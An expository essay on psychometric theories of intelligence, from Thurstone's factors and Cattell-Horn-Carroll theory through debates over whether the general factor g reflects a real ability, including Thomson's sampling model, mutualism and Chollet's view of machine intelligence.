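The general ability had disappeared because of the rotation. In the earlier words-and-shapes example, rotating to simple structure gives two separate abilities rather than a general ability and a contrast. But each word test still has a loading of 0.14 on the shape ability, which comes from what all four tests share. An oblique rotation can bring these small loadings down to zero, but the two abilities then correlate at 0.38. So the general ability is still present, as a correlation between the factors.

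Thurstone already preferred oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, when he ran the study. But colleagues he respected had warned him that readers would find correlated factors completely unacceptable, so he published uncorrelated ones. Later he let the factors correlate and factor-analyzed their correlations. This produced several "second-order" factors, one of which agreed very well with Spearman's *g*. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) also reports a general factor among 170 first-year engineering students and notes that Thurstone and his wife Thelma had found one among eighth-grade children.

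Thurstone complained that critics emphasised this concession and ignored his progress in mapping the narrower abilities. His complaint was reasonable, because when Holzinger and Harman (1938) reanalysed the same fifty-seven tests with a bifactor model, which includes a general factor, their group factors closely matched the ones Thurstone had described.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell proposed in 1941 that *g* was two abilities. *Contemporary Theories of Intelligence* defines fluid intelligence as the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Cattell thought this ability was mostly biological. Crystallized intelligence depends on knowledge picked up from education and culture, such as the meanings of words. The two also change differently with age. A seventy-year-old will usually do worse than a thirty-year-old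 on unfamiliar puzzles, but may well know more words.

Cattell's student John Horn thought two abilities were too few. By 1968 he had added four more, and by the mid-1990s his list had nine or ten, including short-term memory, visualisation and processing speed. Horn put no general factor above them, because he regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction and not as something in the brain.

### Carroll's survey

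By this time researchers had proposed far too many abilities. J. P. Guilford's model of the intellect alone allowed for 150. In 1981 the American psychologist John Carroll began to reanalyse the old data with one consistent method, and his book *Human cognitive abilities* (1993) presents the results for more than 460 datasets.

Carroll first factored the tests, allowing the factors to correlate, and then factored the correlations between the factors. He then calculated how much each test depended on *g* and how much on the part of a narrower factor that is independent of *g*. He concluded that abilities form three layers, or strata, with about seventy narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. His list of broad abilities resembled Horn's. Horn disagreed with him about *g* but still compared his book to Mendeleev's periodic table.

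Carroll's survey was very large, but the people in it were not a representative sample of humanity. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists the nineteen countries Carroll's data came from. Most are in Europe or the English-speaking world, South Africa is the only one in Africa, and neither India nor China is on the list.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The standard taxonomy today, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, is named after all three men, but they never agreed on a joint theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, explains that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999. One publisher was developing two intelligence tests, and the people working on them needed a common name for the ideas behind both. Horn and Carroll both came to resent the suggestion that they had settled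 their differences. McGrew, who worked with both men, now recommends the plural, CHC "theories".

Kaufman and colleagues list ten broad abilities. Psychologists have since split one of them, long-term storage and retrieval, into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, which makes eleven:

| Broad ability | A sample task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Work out the rule that decides which coloured shapes belong to a set |
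| Comprehension-knowledge, or crystallized intelligence (Gc) | Explain what a word means |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Repeat a list of digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Learn the names of a dozen imaginary creatures |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Name as many foods as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Decide which drawings show the same block from different angles |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Hear the separate sounds of a word and say the whole word |
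| Processing speed (Gs) | Circle the two identical numbers in each row, against the clock |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Solve an equation |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Fill in the missing word in a passage |
| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Press a button as soon as a light comes on |

Most intelligence tests cover between four and seven of these abilities. School achievement tests measure quantitative knowledge and reading and writing instead. According to Kaufman and colleagues, no standardised test measured reaction and decision speed as of 2012. Researchers have also begun to use these abilities as a checklist for AI systems.

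### How strong is g?

The general factor (*g*) typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance in a battery of tests, though some sources put the upper end at 60%. In one Scottish sample that took the eleven parts of a standard adult intelligence test, the first principal component accounted for 48%, and a factor would account for a little less. The general factor accounted for about 63% of the variance in Spearman's six school measures. *g* is usually the largest single source of differences in test scores, but half or more of the variance typically comes from other sources.

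Tests differ in how much they depend on *g*. Vocabulary tests and abstract puzzles usually have high loadings on *g*, around 0.8. Repeating digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating them forwards, and loadings generally rise with the amount of mental manipulation a test requires.

Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether *g* is only a product of the particular tests in a battery by comparing the general factors from different batteries. In 2004, they found correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between the general factors of three batteries taken by the same 436 adults. In 2008, they repeated the analysis with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. All the correlations were at least 0.95 except those involving one battery of just four similar reasoning tests, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. These correlations are between latent variables, with measurement error removed, so two actual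 IQ scores for the same person will agree less well. They are still good evidence that batteries with enough variety rank people on much the same thing, but they don't establish what that thing is.

*g* also predicts how well people do outside intelligence tests, most strongly at school. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found that the general factor at age eleven correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in examination results at sixteen.

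The evidence that general ability predicts job performance has weakened. For many years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Reviews of this kind adjust correlations upwards because employers tend to hire high scorers, which narrows the range of ability among the people studied. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had made this adjustment for many studies that didn't need it, and they lowered the estimate to 0.31. A later analysis by Sackett's group, using only studies from this century, put it at 0.22. At that correlation, general ability accounts for about 5% of the variance in job performance, down from 26% in the 1998 review.

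Whether the broad abilities seem to predict anything beyond *g* depends partly on how researchers divide the variance that both can explain. *The Great Debate* (Kell and Lang, 2018) describes how studies from the 1980s to the early 2000s consistently found that specific abilities added very little. Suppose that *g* alone explains 20% of the variance in grades, verbal ability alone explains 18%, and both together explain 22%. A researcher who follows the hierarchical model enters *g* first, which attributes 20% to *g* and 2% to verbal ability. Entering verbal ability first would attribute 18% to it and only 4% to *g*. Averaging the two orders gives 12% for *g* and 10% for verbal ability. Kell and Lang note that researchers who divide the shared variance in ways like this, as the bifactor view encourages, often find that specific abilities matter a lot. The predictions are equally accurate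 however the variance is divided, so this disagreement is more about interpretation than data.

### Does the structure depend on who takes the tests?

Spearman suggested in 1927 that correlations between tests are weaker among more able people, an idea psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives an example in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. Across seven other tests, the first principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. The figures were 52.9% and 46.2% when the researchers divided the children by a spatial test instead, and 46.2% and 40.9% when they used a numerical test. One interpretation is that able people are more specialised,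 so their ability with numbers predicts their ability with words less well.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations and *g* loadings fall as ability rises. But the effect doesn't appear reliably in single studies. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The first component was always larger in the less able half, but the difference was usually not statistically significant.

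The effect could also come from the tests. If a test has too many easy questions, the best test-takers bunch together near the top of the scale. The test then barely separates them, so their scores correlate less with everything else even if their abilities are no more specialised than anyone else's. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, simulated this situation, another in which the sample contained too few of the most able people, and a third in which diminishing returns were real. They analysed all three simulations, and the scores of about 11,000 military school recruits, using a method that lets loadings change with ability. The method didn't clearly distinguish the real effect from the artificial ones. Loadings fell more steeply with ability in the simulation with too few able people than in the one with real diminishing returns. The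 law could still be true, but an average over hundreds of studies is less convincing evidence for it, since many of them may have had tests or samples with the same faults.

The structure also changes with age. Blum and Holling found higher *g* loadings in older groups. But Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey's *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025), which followed 17,979 American children, found that loadings on *g* stayed about the same as the children grew up, while most loadings on specific domains such as reading and mathematics increased. The researchers had expected schooling to affect the domains more than *g*. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* reports that the abilities of a group of Scots became more closely related between 70 and 82. Fluid abilities also became more central to *g* and crystallized abilities less so, which means that *g* was a slightly different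 mixture of abilities at 82 than at 70.

### Where CHC theory is still disputed

Psychologists disagree about how many broad abilities there are. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, from 2025, gives about eight, with more than eighty narrow abilities below them. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a model with seventeen, three of them unconfirmed, and says that leading experts would accept perhaps twenty. But *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of Carroll's datasets with newer methods and concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors from most of them. It also found that almost all of these factors added little or nothing useful beyond *g*.

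The boundaries between abilities also depend on which tests are used. McGrew compares two analyses of successive editions of the same test series. In one, recognising pictures and identifying incomplete drawings helped to define a visual factor. The other included more tests of rotating shapes. These defined the visual factor, and the two picture tests were grouped with the memory tests instead. Johnson and Thomas Bouchard have proposed replacing fluid and crystallized abilities with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation ones.

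Critics have also called the evidence for CHC theory circular, because test authors used the theory to design their tests and then used the scores to confirm it. McGrew, one of those authors, accepts that the criticism was fair in the early years but considers it out of date. He cites an analysis of six batteries that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. That is better evidence, although CHC theory had by then shaped most of the major batteries.

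Researchers disagree most about whether *g* belongs at the top. Kaufman and colleagues describe a version of CHC theory that no longer explicitly includes *g*, but more recent accounts include it again. Cattell took a position between Horn's and Carroll's, proposing several general capacities, such as reasoning, memory and speed, instead of one. The psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson argued that *g* and fluid reasoning are the same or nearly the same.

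McGrew tried to settle the matter with an analysis that he and Carroll had begun in 2003, a few weeks before Carroll died. It covers 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. All 46 tests load on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 load at 0.50 or more. In a hierarchical version of the analysis, fluid reasoning loads on *g* at 0.83 and crystallized intelligence at 0.89, which is evidence against Gustafsson's proposal. McGrew concludes that Carroll was right and Horn was wrong.

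The evidence against Horn is weaker than this suggests. Those two loadings imply that fluid and crystallized intelligence correlate at about 0.83 × 0.89 = 0.74, but Horn could accept that correlation, and all the others, without accepting that a general ability produces them. Carroll was less certain about *g* than his reputation implies. After his survey, he wrote that it might turn out to be "merely a mathematical artifact".

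## How does the holistic tradition explain intelligence?

Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, but both looked for intelligence in the correlations between tests. Other psychologists have started from what a person can do with everything they have learned. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* calls this the developmental or holistic tradition, and takes the distinction between the two approaches from a 2011 chapter by Charlie Reeve and Silvia Bonaccio.

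De Ribaupierre and Lecerf (2017), in *Intelligence and Cognitive Development*, divide the field differently, into three traditions based on what each one compares. Psychometricians compare people, developmental psychologists compare ages, and cognitive psychologists compare tasks. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget objected that intelligence testers recorded only scores, which are products of thinking, and ignored the processes behind them. Kaufman (2017) uses "whole person" in yet another sense, and wants schools to look beyond how pupils rank on standardised tests.

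Cattell belongs to both the factor-analytic and holistic traditions. He used factor analysis to argue for fluid and crystallized intelligence, but his account of how one turns into the other is developmental.

### Binet, Wechsler and the single total

In 1904 the French government appointed a commission to decide which children needed special classes, and Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first modern intelligence scale to help. They thought the core of intelligence was judgement, which they also called good sense. Ackerman (2022), in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, describes the scale as a mixture of tasks that tested mental processes, such as comparing weights or remembering objects, and tasks that tested knowledge, such as naming objects or recognising food.

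Binet and Simon combined the results into one "mental age" rather than trying to separate these abilities, so a nine-year-old who did as well as a typical six-year-old had a mental age of six. They regarded a gap of two or three years as a serious sign, but only alongside a medical examination and a check of what the child had learned. They thought that attention, will and courage mattered a great deal at school, and described life as less "a conflict of intelligences" than "a combat of characters". They believed a child's relative standing could change, and recommended exercises in attention and discipline for children who had fallen behind.

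The American psychologist Lewis Terman turned mental age into an intelligence quotient (IQ) by dividing it by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. The nine-year-old above would have an IQ of 67. Unlike Binet, Terman believed IQ was largely fixed.

David Wechsler, who published a widely used test for adults in the late 1930s, defined intelligence as a "global capacity" to act with a purpose, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings. He called it global because it shows in a person's behaviour as a whole. He thought that drive and persistence contributed to it, along with the abilities his test measured. Even so, his test produces an IQ by adding up scores on separate subtests.

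A total of this kind comes close to measuring *g*, whatever its author believes. In the earlier four-test example, the unweighted sum of the scores correlates with the factor at 0.87, and the best weighting only raises this to 0.89. So IQ scores can't settle the argument between Spearman and Wechsler. Spearman held that adding up many tests cancels out luck and special skills, leaving the one ability behind them all. Wechsler saw the tests as samples of the many things a person can do, which need not have a single ability behind them.

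### Cattell's investment theory

Cattell proposed that people develop crystallized ability by investing fluid ability in learning. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence in the Formation of Crystalized Intelligence* quotes his summary, in which this year's crystallized ability depends on last year's fluid ability and last year's interest in schoolwork and abstract problems.

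The process repeats every year, so small differences add up. Suppose two girls reason equally well at eleven, but one reads for pleasure and the other doesn't. By sixteen, the first will know many more words, even if they still do equally well on unfamiliar puzzles. A third girl, who reasons better than either, will learn more from the same lessons in every subject.

This would explain the positive manifold. Marks in French and history correlate because pupils use the same fluid ability to learn both, even if knowing French is no help in history. The correlation is imperfect because pupils also differ in their interests, their teachers and the time they spend on each subject. Spending more time on one subject also leaves less for others, which should make abilities diverge.

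*Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* points out that Cattell left open how ability and interest combine. Their effects might add, in which case more interest would bring the same amount of extra knowledge to everyone. Or they might interact, so that interest benefits fast learners more.

Some evidence suggests that interest matters. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* reports that a meta-analysis by Sophie von Stumm and Ackerman found an average correlation of 0.30 between cognitive ability and "investment traits" such as openness to experience. That amounts to 9% of the variance. Curiosity may lead people to learn more, but the correlation could also arise because people who find learning easy become more curious.

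Two later findings don't fit the theory well. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported that, in adolescents and young adults tested twice, reasoning and vocabulary each helped the other to grow. Investment theory predicts the effect of reasoning on vocabulary but not the reverse. Cattell also thought that fluid ability was more biological than crystallized ability, yet a 2013 study by Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues found that the tests most dependent on culture were often the most heritable. This suggests that the split between a biological ability and a cultural one is too simple, though it doesn't refute the idea that people invest ability in learning.

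### Ackerman and the knowledge of adults

Children at the same school study much the same things, so one test of general knowledge can sample what most of them have learned. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains that after they leave school, the content of their crystallized intelligence depends on the studies, jobs and hobbies they choose. For example, a nurse and an electrician may both have learned a great deal since leaving school, with little overlap in what they learned.

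The American psychologist Phillip Ackerman has argued that intelligence tests miss most of this. In *Adult Intelligence* (1996), he traces the problem to a choice by Binet and Simon. They wanted to predict how children would do at school regardless of their family's position, so they preferred testing mental processes to testing knowledge. Later psychologists mostly made tests for adults by adding harder questions of the same kind. But adults at work rarely face completely new problems, and practical tasks such as building a house take more than memorised physics formulas.

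Test authors also have a reason to leave expertise out. *Trait Complexes, Cognitive Investment, Domain Knowledge* explains that ability tests sample very broadly so that expertise in one field has little effect on the total score. If a general battery included a test of heart surgery, almost everyone would score near zero on it. A factor analyst would probably drop the surgery test, like the crayon test, because the scores would hardly vary.

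Ackerman calls his own theory PPIK, for intelligence-as-process, personality, interests and intelligence-as-knowledge. It extends Cattell's idea by saying more about what directs the investment. According to *Interest–Ability Profiles*, abilities and interests tend to form three clusters, or "trait complexes":

- Science and mathematics: numerical and spatial ability, with an interest in practical work and investigation.
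- Intellectual and cultural: verbal ability, with an interest in investigation and the arts.
- Social: an interest in helping or leading people, with no particular ability attached.

A teenager with good spatial ability who likes taking machines apart will probably choose activities that teach her more about machines. Ackerman counts what she learns as part of her intelligence.

Ackerman (2000), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence*, tested the theory on 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62. They completed tests of fluid and crystallized ability, questionnaires on personality and interests, and knowledge tests in a wide range of subjects, including art, music, law, technology and astronomy (*When Does Intelligence Peak?*, Scientific American). Middle-aged adults knew more than younger ones in many subjects, but older people did worse in physics, chemistry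 and biology. Scores in these three subjects also had the strongest correlations with fluid ability. Intellectual curiosity predicted knowledge even after Ackerman controlled for standard ability scores.

These results fit the theory well, but Ackerman tested everyone at about the same time, so the older adults also belonged to an earlier generation with different schooling. The larger claim, that an expert's knowledge "is intelligence", depends partly on how we define the word. Someone who reserves "intelligence" for fluid reasoning could accept all of Ackerman's data and still say that middle-aged people are less intelligent but know more.

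A more practical test is whether knowledge or mental processes better predict success. Ackerman's 2022 review compares the two halves of Wechsler's tests. The verbal half mostly tests knowledge, such as general information, while the performance half mostly tests processes, such as copying patterns with blocks. These are their correlations with grades:

| Students | Verbal half | Performance half |
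|---|---|---|
| 30 at the University of Arizona | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 98 at high school | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 335 at college | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The verbal half predicted grades better in all three groups. But schools and colleges teach and examine mostly in words, so the verbal tests may have done better because they resembled the coursework. Ackerman argues that a test predicts best when its content matches the outcome, as a mathematics test does for engineering grades. He thinks the limited evidence favours tests of knowledge, but says the question is still open after nearly 120 years of intelligence testing.

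### Gardner and Sternberg

Two other well-known theories also define intelligence more broadly than *g*, although psychologists don't always class them as holistic. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, from 1983, divides the mind into separate intelligences, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as a whole. The later version of the theory has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising and classifying things in nature). Gardner relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and prodigies who are exceptional in a single field.

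If the eight intelligences are independent, tests of different ones should hardly correlate. *Beyond g*, a 2006 paper by Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, tested 200 people using two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general ability. The results showed a positive manifold and a large general factor, on which mathematical reasoning and a naturalistic classification task had the highest loadings. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with the test of general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not.

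Gardner's intelligences could still exist as group factors below *g*. In that case, the two linguistic tests should correlate with each other more strongly than their *g* loadings predict, and so should the two spatial tests. RIOT IQ (2026), a company that sells an IQ test, notes that these extra correlations were weak in most of the eight domains. Visser's results are therefore strong evidence against the independence of linguistic, logical and spatial ability, and only weak evidence for the rest of the scheme. They support Gardner more on music and movement, although a critic could reply that these are talents and not kinds of intelligence. Gardner's other defence is that ordinary test formats favour linguistic and analytical ability whatever they are meant to measure. This is possible, but he has resisted developing a standard test of his own that could show it.

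Robert Sternberg's triarchic theory divides intelligence into analytical ability, which ordinary tests measure; creative ability, for coming up with new ideas; and practical ability, for getting things done in everyday life. He thinks people succeed by making the most of their strengths and finding ways around their weaknesses.

Sternberg applied the theory to college admissions in the Rainbow Project, supported by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. According to Education Week (2008), 1,013 high school students and college freshmen from fifteen schools took the tests in 2001. The tasks included captioning *New Yorker* cartoons and writing stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers". Sternberg said in Yale Daily News' *Prof says revised SAT won't make the grade* (2005) that the new test "doubled prediction" of success at college, based on results from about 800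 students at thirteen colleges. He also reported smaller differences between ethnic groups than on the SAT.

Doubling the variance explained from 10% to 20% would raise the correlation with grades only from 0.32 to 0.45. A formula that combines many tests is also more likely to fit chance patterns in one sample, so it needs to be checked on new students. Better prediction wouldn't show that there are three separate abilities, either. When Sternberg and his collaborators factor-analysed the Rainbow scores, the multiple-choice tests clustered together whether they were meant to measure analytical, creative or practical ability, so the format of the questions apparently mattered more than the theory's categories.

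Critics had already raised similar doubts in 2003. Nathan Brody reanalysed data from an earlier test of Sternberg's and argued that its three scores were related to one another and to *g*. Linda Gottfredson argued that Sternberg's case for a separate practical intelligence rested on a few small studies and ignored most of the evidence that *g* predicts success in everyday life. These criticisms weaken the claim that creativity and practical sense, as Sternberg measured them, are independent of general ability, though colleges may still be right to look for creative and practical students.

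### Chollet: having a skill and acquiring one

The dispute about whether intelligence is the ability to learn or the resulting knowledge also arises for machines. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. The paper argues that skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

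Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and both learn to win 90% of their games at a new board game. One needs twenty practice games and the other twenty million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

*Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* links this distinction to crystallized and fluid ability. Chollet disagrees with Ackerman, who considers a surgeon's knowledge a form of intelligence. Chollet sees that knowledge as a product of intelligence, and argues that we can't tell how much intelligence it took without knowing how much training the surgeon had. With people, we can often make a reasonable guess. Two sixteen-year-olds at the same school have had roughly similar lessons, so the one who knows more words has probably learned more efficiently. AI developers can give one model thousands of times as much training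 data as another, so a high score alone is much weaker evidence that a model learns efficiently.

To measure efficiency, Chollet proposed puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to be new to everyone. Ackerman explains that novelty is hard to guarantee even with people. Some test-takers will have met similar puzzles before, practice improves scores, and scores after practice correlate less with other measures of general intelligence. A developer who trains a model on thousands of similar grids creates the same problem on a larger scale.

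These differences in experience are one reason to take seriously the survey's suggestion that the factor model should depend on the nature of the entity. The survey also cites a 2010 study in which Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of people various tasks to do together and found a general factor in the groups' scores. This factor correlated more strongly with the members' average social sensitivity than with their average or highest individual intelligence. So a general factor in groups' scores need not be just the sum of the members' own *g*.

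## Does a general factor prove that a general ability exists?

Woolley's groups had a general factor even though their members didn't share a brain, so a general factor need not be an ability inside whatever took the tests. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) points out that even for individuals, psychologists use *g* to mean two different things. One is a summary of the correlations between tests, which is well established. The other is a real property of people, perhaps of their brains, that makes the scores correlate, and its existence is much more controversial.

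A cost-of-living index summarizes prices. It rises when rent, food and fuel get more expensive, but it doesn't cause the increases. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, suggested that factors might be no more real than such an index. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway similarly treat IQ as an index of specific abilities rather than a sign of a general one. A school can still use *g* to predict grades without knowing what produces *g*.

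### Positive correlations guarantee a general factor

When all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component has a positive weight on every test, because tests that rise and fall together would partly cancel out if their weights had opposite signs. The share of variance the component accounts for depends mostly on how large the correlations are. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the component accounts for 46% of the variance, regardless of why the tests correlate.

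The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, made the same point with random numbers. He generated a thousand tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no common cause behind them. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real batteries. The figure was 43% with six tests, and 29% with five tests whose correlations never exceeded 0.5. Since the share falls as tests are added, a large *g* in a battery of twenty or thirty tests is more impressive than these simulations suggest, but it is still evidence only that the correlations are fairly strong throughout.

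Shalizi also analysed ten features of different car models. The leading factor correlated positively with price, weight, horsepower and every other feature except fuel economy, and he interpreted it as the size of the car. This label is reasonable, but it comes from what we already know about cars, not from the analysis. Size may also help to explain the general factor among AI models.

His more disputable claim is that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013) that the correlations also appear in batteries whose designers saw no need for *g*. In the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, for example, all 29 tests correlate positively, although the weakest correlation is only 0.046. All 861 correlations among the 42 tests in the three batteries that Johnson and colleagues compared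 in 2004 are also positive.

Dalliard also describes evidence that is harder to explain by test designers borrowing from one another. It comes from 27 tasks derived from the work of Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops and had little interest in ranking them. In a sample of 150 children, these tasks had loadings of 0.32 to 0.80 on a general factor, and scores on them correlated highly with scores on Wechsler's test. The sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have inflated the correlations but probably didn't create them. Dalliard seems to be right that the positive manifold is a fact about people and needs an explanation, but the general factor is another way of describing that fact, not an explanation of it.

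### Thomson's sampling model

Spearman had a better argument for a general ability than the existence of a general factor, because his correlations also formed a hierarchy, with tetrad differences close to zero. Positive correlations alone don't guarantee this pattern, but Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that it doesn't require a general ability either.

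Thomson imagined ten tests, with a boy's score on each equal to the total of several dice. Some dice counted towards only one test and others towards several, but none counted towards more than five. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. On average, the correlations in the full table differed by only 0.016 from those in a table with a true general factor. Thomson calculated that even a thousand test-takers would not be enough to tell the two tables apart.

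Thomson and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 when there is a general factor, came out at 1.04, and a stricter version came out at 1.01. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed, but replied that a valid test for a general factor should have detected them.

In later versions, Thomson left the overlaps to chance. Suppose the mind contains N independent elements of equal importance, which he called "bonds". One test draws on a random share p of them and another on a random share q. The first test uses pN elements and the second uses qN. On average, a share q of the first test's elements will also be in the second, so the two have pqN in common. The dice formula then gives

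r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

This equals √p × √q, which has the same form as the product of two loadings. A test's loading is the square root of its share of the elements. If tests 1 to 4 draw on shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so they have the same correlations as in the earlier four-test example.

With 10,000 elements, for example, test 1 uses 6,400, test 2 uses 4,900 and they share 3,136, so their correlation is 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. All the tetrad differences are zero, so a factor analyst would find one factor that fits perfectly. That factor is the total of all 10,000 elements, since its correlation with each test equals that test's loading. But the elements are independent, and two people with the same total can be good at quite different things.

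Tredoux objects that Thomson only cut *g* into pieces. Any element can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small general ability, and Thomson had to assume that tests differ in how many elements they use. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's later claim that the laws of chance alone explain the pattern. But Spearman's inference still fails, because a large collection of unrelated abilities is not one ability. Thomson originally concluded only that the mathematics left the existence of general ability an open question.

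Sampling has other problems as a theory of the mind. Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, two prominent defenders of *g*, pointed out that some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, though the tasks look alike. Both objections depend on guessing how many elements a task uses, because nobody can count them. Their third objection is stronger: brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves others intact, which is surprising if most tests share most of their elements. Random draws also produce only a single factor, so the model needs something extra to explain broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability.

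### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. They compare the mind to a lake. If clear water, plentiful plants and varied fish tend to occur together, the plants and fish may be helping each other, and an ecologist doesn't have to suppose that lakes have a general factor of health. Similarly, a better memory helps a child learn strategies for solving problems, and better strategies help the child use memory efficiently.

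Their model borrows an equation that biologists use for populations of species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability i grows. On the right, xᵢ is its present level, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at Kᵢ. The second adds up the help from all the other abilities, with Mᵢⱼ measuring how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

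xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose reasoning and vocabulary help each other grow with a strength of 0.2. One girl has a K of 2 for both abilities, and both settle at 2.5. A second girl also has a K of 2 for vocabulary, but her K for reasoning is 4. Her reasoning settles at 4.58 and her vocabulary at 2.92. Her vocabulary ends up better than the first girl's only because her stronger reasoning helped it grow more.

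Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew all the K values independently, so nobody had a general ability. The abilities were uncorrelated without mutual help, but setting every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05 raised the correlations to about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. A third simulation gave almost the same results without mutual help, using K values that correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general ability influenced them all.

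The pattern persisted when up to a fifth of the links were negative, so that some abilities hindered others. When van der Maas and colleagues made the links strong within four groups of abilities (0.08) and weak between groups (0.02), a hierarchical model with four broad factors and *g* fitted well. So mutualism can produce the structure of CHC theory, but random sampling can't. Mutualism also explains the effects of brain damage better, because two abilities may have helped each other in childhood without using the same processes in adulthood.

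In this model, an ability can have a high *g* loading because it improves many other abilities or because many others improve it. So we can't tell from vocabulary's high loading whether a large vocabulary makes people better at other things.

Some direct evidence supports mutual help, including Kievit's finding that reasoning and vocabulary each predicted growth in the other. But *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested another prediction, that *g* should get stronger as abilities have time to interact. Among 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, its strength increased only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests at each age. This counts against a slow build-up of *g*, but less against mutualism in general. When the links between abilities are set to 0.065 instead of 0.05, the simulated *g* strengthens very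 early and then stays about the same. Mutualism is also harder to refute because it can produce either pattern.

### Process overlap theory

In 2016, Kovacs and Conway updated Thomson's model with process overlap theory, which they based on specific kinds of elements. Some are verbal, spatial or other processes that belong to one domain. Others are executive processes, which control attention in many kinds of task, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Many tests draw on the executive processes, so their scores correlate, but no single process is necessary for every item on every test. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another.

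Unlike Thomson's bonds, the two kinds of process can't make up for each other. In the version that Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, used for simulations, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − b₂)))

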